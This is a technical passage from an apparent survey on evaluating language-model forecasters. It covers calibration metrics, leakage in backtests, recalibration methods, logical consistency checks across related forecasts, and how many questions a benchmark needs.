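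All these scores mix calibration with discrimination, and the evidence on calibration alone comes from older models. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) used 1,614 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4's stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.104 and a Brier score of 0.146, compared with 0.055 and 0.061 for the human crowd. The crowd had an advantage because people could update their forecasts on news that arrived after the models' training data ended.

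Human crowds are not perfectly calibrated either. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an October study of about a million resolved questions and contracts. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some areas with serious consequences.

### Leaks, copied prices and shared causes

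Events can take months to resolve, so researchers often use backtests, in which a model forecasts past events as if from an earlier date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how information about the outcome can leak into such tests.

A backtest question can sometimes reveal its own answer. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model given this question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is no, because the experimenters must already know the answer, and they could not have known it was yes until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another gave away their answers in a similar way. They propose using only questions whose answers would be known by the time of the backtest, whatever those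 answers were.

Questions written from later news articles have a different bias, because journalists mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance. In one dataset made from news articles, even weak classifiers that used such patterns were right more than 80% of the time.

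Search tools leak later information even when the experimenter restricts them to older pages. Some pages keep their original date after they are updated. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo among pages from before October 2024 and found one dated January 2024 that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize the group won that October. Search engines also use more recent data to rank old pages. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic.

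A model's training data may also cover events after its stated cutoff date. GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, normally answered that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. This isn't conclusive, because newspapers in October had already discussed a possible November meeting. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release. KalshiBench left no such gap. Two of the models it tested had cutoffs in October 2025, and its questions closed in October and November of that year.

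Even when no outcome leaks, models with later training cutoffs have more information about the situation just before the event. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that this can help a model search more effectively in a backtest. A newer model can therefore appear to forecast better than an older one when it only has more recent information.

Live tests avoid these leaks, but a model can still copy other people's forecasts. For market questions, ForecastBench's tournament includes the current market price in the prompt. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. Copying a good forecast is sensible, but it shows little about the model's own forecasting ability.

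*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous author, measured how much the prices help. ForecastBench runs some models twice on the same questions, with and without the price. Scores are on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. As of August 2026, these models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. A program that only repeated the price would have scored 70.9.

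Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The comparison is demanding because the price in the prompt was ten days older. Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market in tests without the correction, which Dominus considers fair because other people had already singled out these two. But the Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system because of its position on the same leaderboard, so the system's uncorrected result probably overstates the evidence.

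Forecasting questions can also depend on a shared cause. Suppose a benchmark asks about 100 policies that will all happen if one party wins an election and none will otherwise, and the election is a toss-up. A forecaster who gives each policy 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. One who gives each 95% has an expected score of 0.4525, but scores 0.0025 if that party wins. The overconfident forecaster has a 50% chance of beating the honest one. If many models take part, some will probably bet on the right party by luck, and one of them is likely to rank first. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, so that a forecaster would have to be lucky repeatedly.

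Scoring many questions that depend on the same outcome can also distort calibration scores. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, 100 cardinals enter a conclave and one becomes pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster's ECE is about 0.01, because 20% of the favourites win rather than the forecast 10%. The Brier score, for which lower is better, correctly favours the informed forecaster, who scores 0.0085 against 0.0099.

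Brier scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable, because the score's uncertainty term depends on how often the events happen. A forecaster who always gives the base rate scores 0.24 when 40% of events happen and 0.0475 when 5% do. On ForecastBench, half of the market questions had prices within five cents of zero or one dollar, according to Dominus. Claude's 0.227 on KalshiBench therefore doesn't mean it forecasts less than half as well as GPT-4.5, which scored 0.101 on ForecastBench.

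### What miscalibration costs a user

Suppose a model gives an event a 95% chance, and a contract that pays one dollar if the event happens costs 90 cents. If that probability is correct, the buyer gains 5 cents on average. But if such claims come true only 73% of the time, as in KalshiBench, the buyer loses 17 cents on average, or 19% of the price.

The actual loss could be larger. The 27% error rate covers all of the models' high-confidence answers, but a trader would buy only when the model was more confident than the market. Markets usually forecast better than models, so the model's high-confidence answers are most likely to be wrong in these cases.

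Overconfidence has similar costs outside markets. Suppose a company can pay $10,000 for a backup supplier, and would lose $100,000 if its main supplier failed and it had no backup. The backup is worth buying if the chance of failure is above 10%. If a model's estimate is 5%, a company relying on it would go without. If the true chance is 27%, the expected loss is $27,000, so relying on the model costs the company $17,000 on average. An error costs nothing if the estimate and the true chance are on the same side of 10%. For example, the company would still be right to buy the backup if the estimate were 30% and the true chance were 60%.

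Miscalibration also does less harm when the user knows about it. A trader who knows that events the model gives a 95% probability happen 73% of the time can refuse to pay more than 73 cents for a contract that pays $1 if such an event happens.

### Averaging and recalibration

The simplest remedy is to average several forecasts. Dai and colleagues found that averaging three of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts lowered its Brier score only from 0.146 to 0.143. Averaging ten of Qwen3-32B's forecasts lowered its score more, from 0.158 to 0.143. Neither model became much better calibrated, because averaging removes only random error, as with the census estimates.

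Averaging forecasts from different systems helps as long as all the systems are good. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the best bot scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In summer, the top ten bots scored −0.3 as a team, while a team of all 274 scored −12.1. Averaging also helps less when the systems are similar. The four models in the World Cup test chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches.

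Recalibration uses past forecasts to learn what a model's probabilities have meant in practice. Platt scaling does this with a curve that has two adjustable numbers, $A$ and $B$. In the version that Dai and colleagues tested, a stated probability $p$ becomes

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(Ap+B)}}$$

With $A = 2.21$ and $B = -1.11$, for example, a stated 95% becomes 73% and a stated 80% becomes 66%. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it replaces the curve with a series of steps and requires only that the corrected probability never falls as the stated one rises. Neither method can reverse the order of two forecasts, so neither can correct a model that ranks a less likely event above a more likely one.

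The table shows results from Dai and colleagues, who fitted the corrections on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket and tested them on later questions from the same platforms. They then tested the corrections for Qwen3-32B on 3,208 questions from Kalshi.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4: Brier | ECE | Qwen3-32B: Brier | ECE | Qwen3-32B on Kalshi: Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
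| Average of 3 or 10 answers | 0.143 | 0.100 | 0.143 | 0.097 | not given | not given |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.038 | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Training on outcomes | not tested | not tested | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.258 | 0.159 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

On the original platforms, Platt scaling cut Claude's ECE by two thirds. On Kalshi, both standard corrections made Qwen's probabilities worse. A likely reason is that a correction fitted on one platform also reflects how often events happen there. Suppose events that a model gives a 60% chance happen 40% of the time on one platform and 60% on another. Lowering 60% to 40% would be right for the first platform but would create a 20-point error on the second. Conformal correction of ranges has the same weakness.

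### Training on outcomes and on crowds

Developers can also train the model itself to forecast by rewarding it for probabilities that score well once the outcome is known. Dai and colleagues tested two open models trained this way, both based on Qwen3. Training lowered the larger model's Brier score from 0.158 to 0.137, but isotonic regression achieved the same improvement without retraining. For the smaller model, training lowered the score from 0.185 to 0.157, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.141.

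Unlike recalibration, training can improve discrimination. It raised the smaller model's AUROC from 0.633 to 0.663. Recalibrating the trained model with isotonic regression lowered its Brier score further, to 0.139.

Training on past events can also leak answers. Paleka and colleagues point out that if a model learns who won an election and then practises on a question about the earlier primaries, it can use the election result to guess the answer. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but then the model only practises forecasting a short time ahead.

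Dai and colleagues' own method, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, leaves the forecasting model unchanged. A second, much smaller language model reads the question and the first model's forecast, and produces a distribution over the event's probability. The basic building block is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean serves as the corrected forecast:

$$\hat p=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

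The spread of the beta distribution measures the calibrator's uncertainty about that forecast. Parameters of 30 and 20 give the same 60% mean as parameters of 3 and 2, but a standard deviation of about 7 points instead of 20.

Outcomes alone can't teach the calibrator which of these to choose. If $y$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, the training penalty for an outcome is

$$-y\ln\hat p-(1-y)\ln(1-\hat p)$$

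The first penalty depends only on the mean, so it is the same for both distributions. Dai and colleagues therefore added a second penalty for differing from the distribution of human forecasts. The calibrator learns a narrow distribution if most people on Metaculus gave a probability near 60%, and a broad one if they disagreed widely. Polymarket doesn't collect individual forecasts, so Dai and colleagues used the range of prices over the life of each market, which reflects changes of opinion over time more than disagreement.

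The calibrator had the best Brier score for all four models in the main comparison. Training it on human forecasts as well as outcomes improved the score only a little. For Claude, the score fell from 0.128 to 0.125, and the gains for the other models were no larger. Adding the human forecasts also slightly worsened calibration, as measured by ECE, for both Qwen models. The spread predicted which forecasts would have large errors better than the models' stated confidence did.

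Much of the improvement seems to come from learning what kinds of event tend to happen. When Dai and colleagues withheld the first model's forecast, the small calibrator scored 0.140 from the question alone, better than Claude's uncorrected 0.146. Claude was much better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but its forecasts were so miscalibrated that it scored worse overall.

The calibrator was also the only one of these methods to improve Qwen3-32B's forecasts on Kalshi, where it lowered the ECE from 0.097 to 0.059. It can adjust its correction to the question, whereas Platt scaling and isotonic regression apply the same correction to every 80% forecast. But Kalshi is another prediction market, and the researchers filtered its questions by topic and trading volume much as they had filtered the training questions. The result is weaker evidence that the calibrator would improve forecasts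 of a company's sales or a patient's recovery, where the questions differ more and there are no crowd forecasts to learn from.

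## Logical agreement between forecasts, and whether it predicts accuracy

Researchers can't score a forecast about 2030 until 2030, when the model that made it will be obsolete, but they can compare the model's answers to related questions today. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using such comparisons to test systems whose answers people can't yet check. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the comparison can't show which. Similarly, a sports record can't get worse over time, but when GPT-4 forecast records for successive years, some of its forecasts did.

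These checks would be much more useful if they also predicted accuracy, because a user could then choose a forecaster for questions about 2030 without waiting for the outcomes. Models with more coherent forecasts do tend to be more accurate. It is less clear that coherence can be used in place of a direct measure of accuracy, because making a model's forecasts coherent often does little to improve their accuracy.

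### What incoherence costs

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a candidate a 50% chance of winning by at least five points but only a 40% chance of winning by at least one. These forecasts are inconsistent because the narrower event has the higher probability.

If the model had to trade at these prices, it would be certain to lose money. Each contract pays $1 if its event happens. A bettor sells the model the narrow contract for 50 cents, buys the broad one for 40, and starts 10 cents ahead. If the candidate wins by five points or more, the two payouts cancel. If the candidate wins by at least one point but less than five, the bettor also collects $1 on the broad contract. Otherwise neither contract pays. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews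 and Sarkar, 2026) builds on a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who showed that a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

Incoherence worsens a forecaster's score even if it never bets. The table compares the original forecasts with a repaired pair, which sets both probabilities to their midpoint, 0.45.

| Result | Bettor's profit | Total squared error at 0.50 and 0.40 | Total squared error at 0.45 and 0.45 |
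|---|---|---|---|
| Wins by five points or more | $0.10 | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Wins by at least one but less than five | $1.10 | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Anything else | $0.10 | 0.410 | 0.405 |

The repaired forecasts have a lower total error in every row. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the general result that, for any incoherent set of probabilities and any continuous proper scoring rule, some coherent set has a better total score in every possible outcome. They also proved that no set beats a coherent one in every outcome. Their proof takes the total score to be the sum of the scores on the separate questions. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) examines when the result holds for scores that aren't sums of this kind.

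The improvement guaranteed by the theorem can be small. If the narrow event has probability $a$ and the broad one a lower probability $b$, moving both to the midpoint always lowers the total squared error by at least $(a-b)^2/2$. (If only the broad event happens, the error falls by a further $a-b$.) For a contradiction of ten percentage points, the guaranteed improvement is therefore only 0.005 in the total, or 0.0025 in the Brier score.

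The guarantee also applies only to the total squared error. If the candidate wins by six points, the repair raises the narrow forecast's squared error from 0.25 to about 0.30 and lowers the broad forecast's by slightly more. Yuan and colleagues point out that if the true probabilities are 30% for the narrow event and 40% for the broad one, the repair changes a broad forecast that was exactly right.

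The theorem compares a forecast only with its own repaired version, so it does not imply that a coherent model is more accurate than an incoherent one. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and whose forecasts are therefore perfectly coherent but useless.

### Ten checks against later outcomes

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) is the founding study of whether coherent models are more accurate in practice. The researchers took 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 from news articles, all about events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o wrote logically related versions of these questions, and a language model then rejected sets that lacked the intended relation. Forecasters built on eight models, including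 GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, answered every question separately.

To put violations of different rules on one scale, the study measures the profit a trader could guarantee. It imagines a market that opens at the model's probabilities. A trader who moves an event's probability from $p$ to $p'$ earns $\ln(p'/p)$ if the event happens and $\ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$ if it doesn't. Suppose the model gives an event probability $p$ and its negation probability $q$, and the trader moves these to $p'$ and $1-p'$. The trader's total profit is

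$$\ln\frac{p'^2}{p(1-q)}\ \text{ if the event happens,}\qquad \ln\frac{(1-p')^2}{(1-p)q}\ \text{ if it doesn't.}$$

The guaranteed profit is highest when the two are equal. Solving for $p'$ gives the violation score:

$$V(p,q)=-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

The trader moves probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 to about 0.45 and 0.55 and earns about 0.01 whatever the outcome. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failed check. The same gap gets a higher score near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by ten points, but they score about 0.057.

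Failures were common. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed on 58% of the negation pairs from the forecasting platforms and 27% of the nested pairs.

The next table gives the correlation between each violation score and the Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that the more coherent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Rule | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
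|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
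| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | The law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. The consequence check, which is the rule for a genus and its family, predicted it only moderately on one set and weakly on the other. Three checks had negative correlations on the news questions. The study's second measure is how far a set of probabilities lies from anything sampling error would explain. Its combined correlations were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66.

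All these figures are based on few forecasters. If each of the eight models were counted as two forecasters, one with written reasoning and one without, there would be 16. With 16 forecasters, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.8. The models are also more than two years old.

### Newer models

Andrews and Sarkar provide the best recent replication. They showed 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. Four basic ranges combine into 14 events, and the models estimated the probability of each event separately. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, once gave 40.0% and 38.3% to two neighbouring ranges, which sum to 78.3%, but 81.7% to the two together.

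Their measure is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of contracts traded. In the election example it is 5 cents, because the bettor makes 10 cents on two $1 contracts. The measure ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings on the two measures agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Stock returns are an unusual test, though, because they are so hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only that would expect a Brier score of about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range. The models therefore differed mainly in how sensible their probabilities were, and incoherence makes probabilities less sensible. Part of the correlation is also automatic, because the dominance theorem guarantees that a coherent version of incoherent forecasts would score better.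 For Mistral, whose profit was 0.199, the improvement would have been at least 0.003, compared with a gap of 0.019 between the best and worst models.

The coherence measure can distinguish models using little data. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in Brier score. The measure can also be used before outcomes are known. For single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, GPT-OSS-120B's guaranteed profit was 0.007 to 0.008, roughly four times its next-day figure.

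However, the results depend heavily on the prompt. Some irrelevant remarks raised GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence about tenfold. One of the most harmful was a user's note that "my gut says the probability is around 70%". A real news headline about the company also made the forecasts less coherent. Asking about all 14 events in one call removed almost all the incoherence, as a single call did for the census areas.

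Training studies give more direct evidence because they follow one model as it changes. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to forecast, then tested it on Paleka and colleagues' long-range checks, which concern events up to 2028. After training, violations of the consequence rule fell by two thirds and violations of the "and" rule fell by three quarters, but performance on the negation rule got worse.

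### Ability, and forecasts that are coherent but empty

One explanation for the correlation is that general ability improves both coherence and accuracy. Fluri and colleagues saw this in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. It sometimes changed its evaluation of a position when they rotated the board in a way that could not affect the game. Giving it eight times as much search made these errors three to almost seven times rarer. The extra search is only meant to find better moves, so consistency improved as a by-product of stronger play.

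Paleka and colleagues compared their checks with a simpler predictor, each model's error rate on the college-level questions of MMLU, a general knowledge exam. This error rate had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined profit measure was only slightly better, at 0.62 and 0.49. The conditional check and the study's second measure had clearly stronger correlations than the exam, so they may measure something about forecasting that the exam doesn't.

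A model can also pass many checks without any knowledge of the subject. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. Such a forecaster passes seven of the ten checks in total and fails only "but", conditional and chained conditional. Those three had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. The other seven may have correlated less with accuracy because a weak model that hedges near 50% looks coherent on them.

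Training for coherence makes this problem worse, because a model can become coherent by giving uninformative answers. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained small models against an opponent that looked for guaranteed profits in their probabilities. The profit available from bets on statements and their negations fell about a hundredfold, but half of the runs ended with such answers. Adding a penalty for poor calibration fixed this without reducing accuracy on other tasks. Even then, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, became almost perfectly coherent while giving most items nearly maximal confidence. It could do both because probabilities of 0 and 1 for a statement and its negation add up to 1, just as 50% for each does.

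### Forcing forecasts to agree

If incoherence caused inaccuracy, removing it should improve accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that writes related questions, gets GPT-4o mini's forecasts for all of them, and replaces the original forecast with the trader's corrected one. Its answers became more coherent on the rule used for the correction, but not reliably on other rules, and its Brier score did not reliably improve. This is consistent with the dominance theorem, because the theorem covers the total score over all the related questions and the study scored only the original question.

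Yuan and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026. They gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, and had another model write roughly six related questions for each, including negations and nested chains. Several methods then revised the forecasts. The main method used a small Qwen model trained to read all the related forecasts and their reasoning, then produce new probabilities. The table shows changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, which had a Brier score of 0.152.

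| Method | Brier score | Nesting violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reviser | −9.3% | −83% |
| Trained reviser, no penalty for incoherence | −9.7% | −37% |
| Trained reviser, reasoning withheld | −2.7% | −79% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 as reviser, with the reasoning | −5.8% | −2% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Smallest change that removes every contradiction | −2.8% | −100% |
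| GPT-5.1 told to remove every contradiction | +4.0% | −100% |

Accuracy and coherence could each improve without the other. When GPT-5.1 revised forecasts without training, accuracy improved but the nesting violations barely changed. When it was told to remove the contradictions, without the earlier reasoning, it removed them all but accuracy fell. Training the small reviser without a penalty for incoherence gave the same accuracy, within the margin of error. So did replacing the related questions with ten runs of the same question (−8.9%). Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from training and from the reasoning, and coherence was a separate benefit.

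The purely arithmetical repair helped so little partly because the added forecasts were worse than the originals. A coherent forecaster gets the same Brier score on an event and on its negation, but GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations. Moving the two sets of forecasts towards each other therefore mixed better forecasts with worse ones.

For census areas the same kind of repair worked much better, lowering Shah and colleagues' median tract error in all nine settings. Several differences could account for this:

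- Block-group estimates add information, whereas a negation or a rewording asks the same thing again and probably repeats the same mistake. If two estimates have errors of equal size with correlation $\rho$, averaging them lowers the mean squared error by a share of $(1-\rho)/2$. That is 40% when $\rho$ is 0.2 but only 5% when it is 0.9.
- The census rule is an equation, and most tracts missed it by a wide margin. A nesting rule is an inequality, so there is nothing to correct unless the model violates it.
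- A tract has one true population. A Brier score also includes the chance in the events themselves, which no repair can reduce.
- Block groups make up a tract by definition, whereas a language model wrote the related forecasting questions and some of the relations may not hold exactly.

Neither study tested these explanations. They suggest that repair is most useful when the related answers draw on different knowledge.

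### Coherent parts, incoherent whole

Contradictions can also arise between models. An AI agent may divide a question among several specialist models and combine their answers. Suppose one model gives the Republican a 60% chance and the Democrat 40%, while another gives 40% and 60%. Each model's forecasts are coherent, but if the agent takes the Republican's chance from the first and the Democrat's from the second, its probabilities sum to 120%. Kotawala proves that combining coherent answers guarantees a coherent result only when no logical rule links questions assigned to different models.

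In one of Kotawala's cases, four specialists each estimated the chance that the largest stock market launch by an American AI startup in 2026 would come from one particular sector. The sectors covered every possibility, but the four probabilities added up to 250%.

The main experiment used four inexpensive models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Kotawala first made each model's answers coherent, then assigned each question in a set to a model at random, so any incoherence in the result came from the mixing. Incoherence appeared in 94% of the sets where exactly one of several outcomes must happen, 66% of negation pairs, 43% of "or" sets and 33% of "and" sets. With stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, it appeared in 98% of the sets of exclusive outcomes, although the typical contradiction was about 40% smaller. Four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 also contradicted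 one another, so differences between models are not the only cause.

Averaging complete sets of answers from all the models would avoid the problem, because an average of coherent forecasts is coherent. But every model would then have to answer every question, which defeats the purpose of dividing the work. Kotawala instead moves the assembled probabilities to the nearest coherent set. This improved the Brier score for negations, "and" sets and exclusive outcomes. The score got slightly worse for "or" sets, though the difference could be due to chance. Kotawala attributes this to a few recorded outcomes that broke the assumed "or" relation, since the dominance theorem doesn't apply when that relation fails.

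To estimate what the contradictions cost a user, Kotawala simulated 1,770 bets by someone who splits a stake in proportion to the agent's probabilities. Repairing the probabilities before betting gained 0.115 nats (natural-log units) per bet, or about 12% more money on the winning outcome. The gain came entirely from the more incoherent half of the bets. A simple check for large contradictions flagged a quarter of all bets, which included 91% of those where repair mattered most.

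The gain almost disappears for bettors who correct the probabilities themselves. On the 1,252 bets with a single winning outcome, it fell from 0.168 nats to 0.006 under two stricter betting rules that make this correction, with a 95% interval that included zero. The 0.115 figure is lower than 0.168 because it also includes bets without a single winning outcome, counting each as zero.

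## What the cases show about building a benchmark

The experiments in the previous sections tested nested claims in different ways.

| Case | What the model gives | Source of truth | Rule tested | Sample | Control for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird groups | p10, p50 and p90 for species counts | One of several checklists | Genus at most family, family at most order | 54 questions | None described |
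| Census areas | Population estimates | Exact census counts | Parts sum to whole | 300 tracts, 964 block groups | Three runs, simulated coherent model |
| Text labels (Joy) | Probabilities of categories and labels | Dataset labels | Sum and product rules | 2,500 texts | Repeated questions for one system |
| Hidden causes (Potash) | Probabilities given some records | Exact calculation | Law of total probability | 95 items | Three wordings of some questions |
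| Fermi problems (Epstein and colleagues) | Ranges at three confidence levels | Approximate answers | None directly | 500 questions | None described |
| Related forecasts (Paleka and colleagues) | Probabilities of future events | Later outcomes | Ten logical rules | 1,242 original questions | A measure that allows for sampling error |

None of these designs has every feature a benchmark for nested categories needs. The census study had exact correct answers and the best control for noise, but it did not collect the models' stated confidence. The bird test collected ranges at every level, but it had few questions and a rule that is easy to satisfy. Joy measured both calibration and coherence, but the number of options changed with the level.

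### Sampling error in coverage and ECE

Suppose 80% of a model's p10 to p90 ranges contain the truth. If $n$ is the number of questions and $c$ is the observed coverage, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}$$

With 54 questions, the margin of error is 11 percentage points, so the model's long-run coverage could be between 69% and 91%. Reducing the margin to three points takes about 680 questions.

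Small samples make coverage imprecise, but they also push expected calibration error (ECE) upwards. ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so chance gaps in different bins can't cancel out. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026), a paper on fitting statistical models to simulations, gives an approximation for the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model shows on average. With $n_b$ of the $N$ answers in bin $b$, and $p_b$ for the confidence at the centre of that bin,

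$$E[\mathrm{ECE}] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sum_b\sqrt{n_b\,p_b(1-p_b)}$$

For 54 answers spread evenly over ten bins, the result is about 0.14, so a perfectly calibrated model's confidence could appear to be off by 14 points on a benchmark of that size. The result falls to 0.03 with 1,000 answers and to 0.01 with about 10,000.

The inflation also depends on how much the model varies its confidence. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% for all 54 answers, they fall into one bin and the expected ECE is only 0.04. In a small test, a model that barely varies its confidence therefore tends to get a lower ECE than an equally well calibrated model that varies it more. This may have contributed to GPT-4o's first place in the bird test.

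Small samples inflate ECE less when a model is badly calibrated. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) calculated ECE on random subsets of a dataset about gender bias and got an average of 0.263 with 50 items and 0.240 with 500. When a model is overconfident in every bin, chance widens some gaps and narrows others, so most of the errors cancel. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the inflation grows as the true error shrinks. ECE is therefore most misleading for the best-calibrated models, which are also the hardest to rank.

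An experimenter can estimate the inflation by simulation, much as Shah and colleagues did for coherence error. The simulation keeps the model's stated probabilities, randomly marks each answer right with its stated probability and wrong otherwise, and calculates the ECE. Repeating this 1,000 times shows what ECE to expect from a perfectly calibrated model that states the same probabilities.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, propose an estimate that needs no bins. They fit a correction to some of the answers, then use the others to check whether it moves the probabilities in the right direction. Let $p_i$ be the stated probability and $y_i$ the outcome, and let $s_i$ be 1 if the correction raises the probability, −1 if it lowers it and 0 if it leaves it alone. The estimate is

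$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i\,(y_i-p_i)$$

Suppose a model's answers at 80% confidence are right 60% of the time, and the correction lowers that confidence. Each right answer then contributes −0.2 and each wrong one 0.8, so the average is 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.2, which is the true gap. A correction in the wrong direction would make the average contribution negative, so on average this method underestimates the calibration error. ECE tends to be too high, so reporting both gives a rough idea of where the true value lies.

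### How many questions a comparison needs

Benchmarks usually exist to compare models, and a comparison needs its own calculation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for two models that answer the same questions:

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference in average score that the experimenter wants to detect. The variance $\omega^2$ measures how much the difference between the models' expected scores varies from question to question. The variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each model's score varies across repeated answers to the same question, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are how many times each model answers each question. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84.

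Testing both models on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because some questions are hard for every model and that shared difficulty cancels when one model's score is subtracted from the other's. In one of Miller's examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this pairing cuts the variance by a third.

The table shows the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect, calculated by inverting the formula. The middle column is in standard deviations of the difference on a single question. The last column is for scores between 0 and 1 and assumes that this standard deviation is one third, as in Miller's example.

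| Questions | Detectable difference, in standard deviations | Detectable difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 0.38 | 0.127 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.030 |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | 0.017 |

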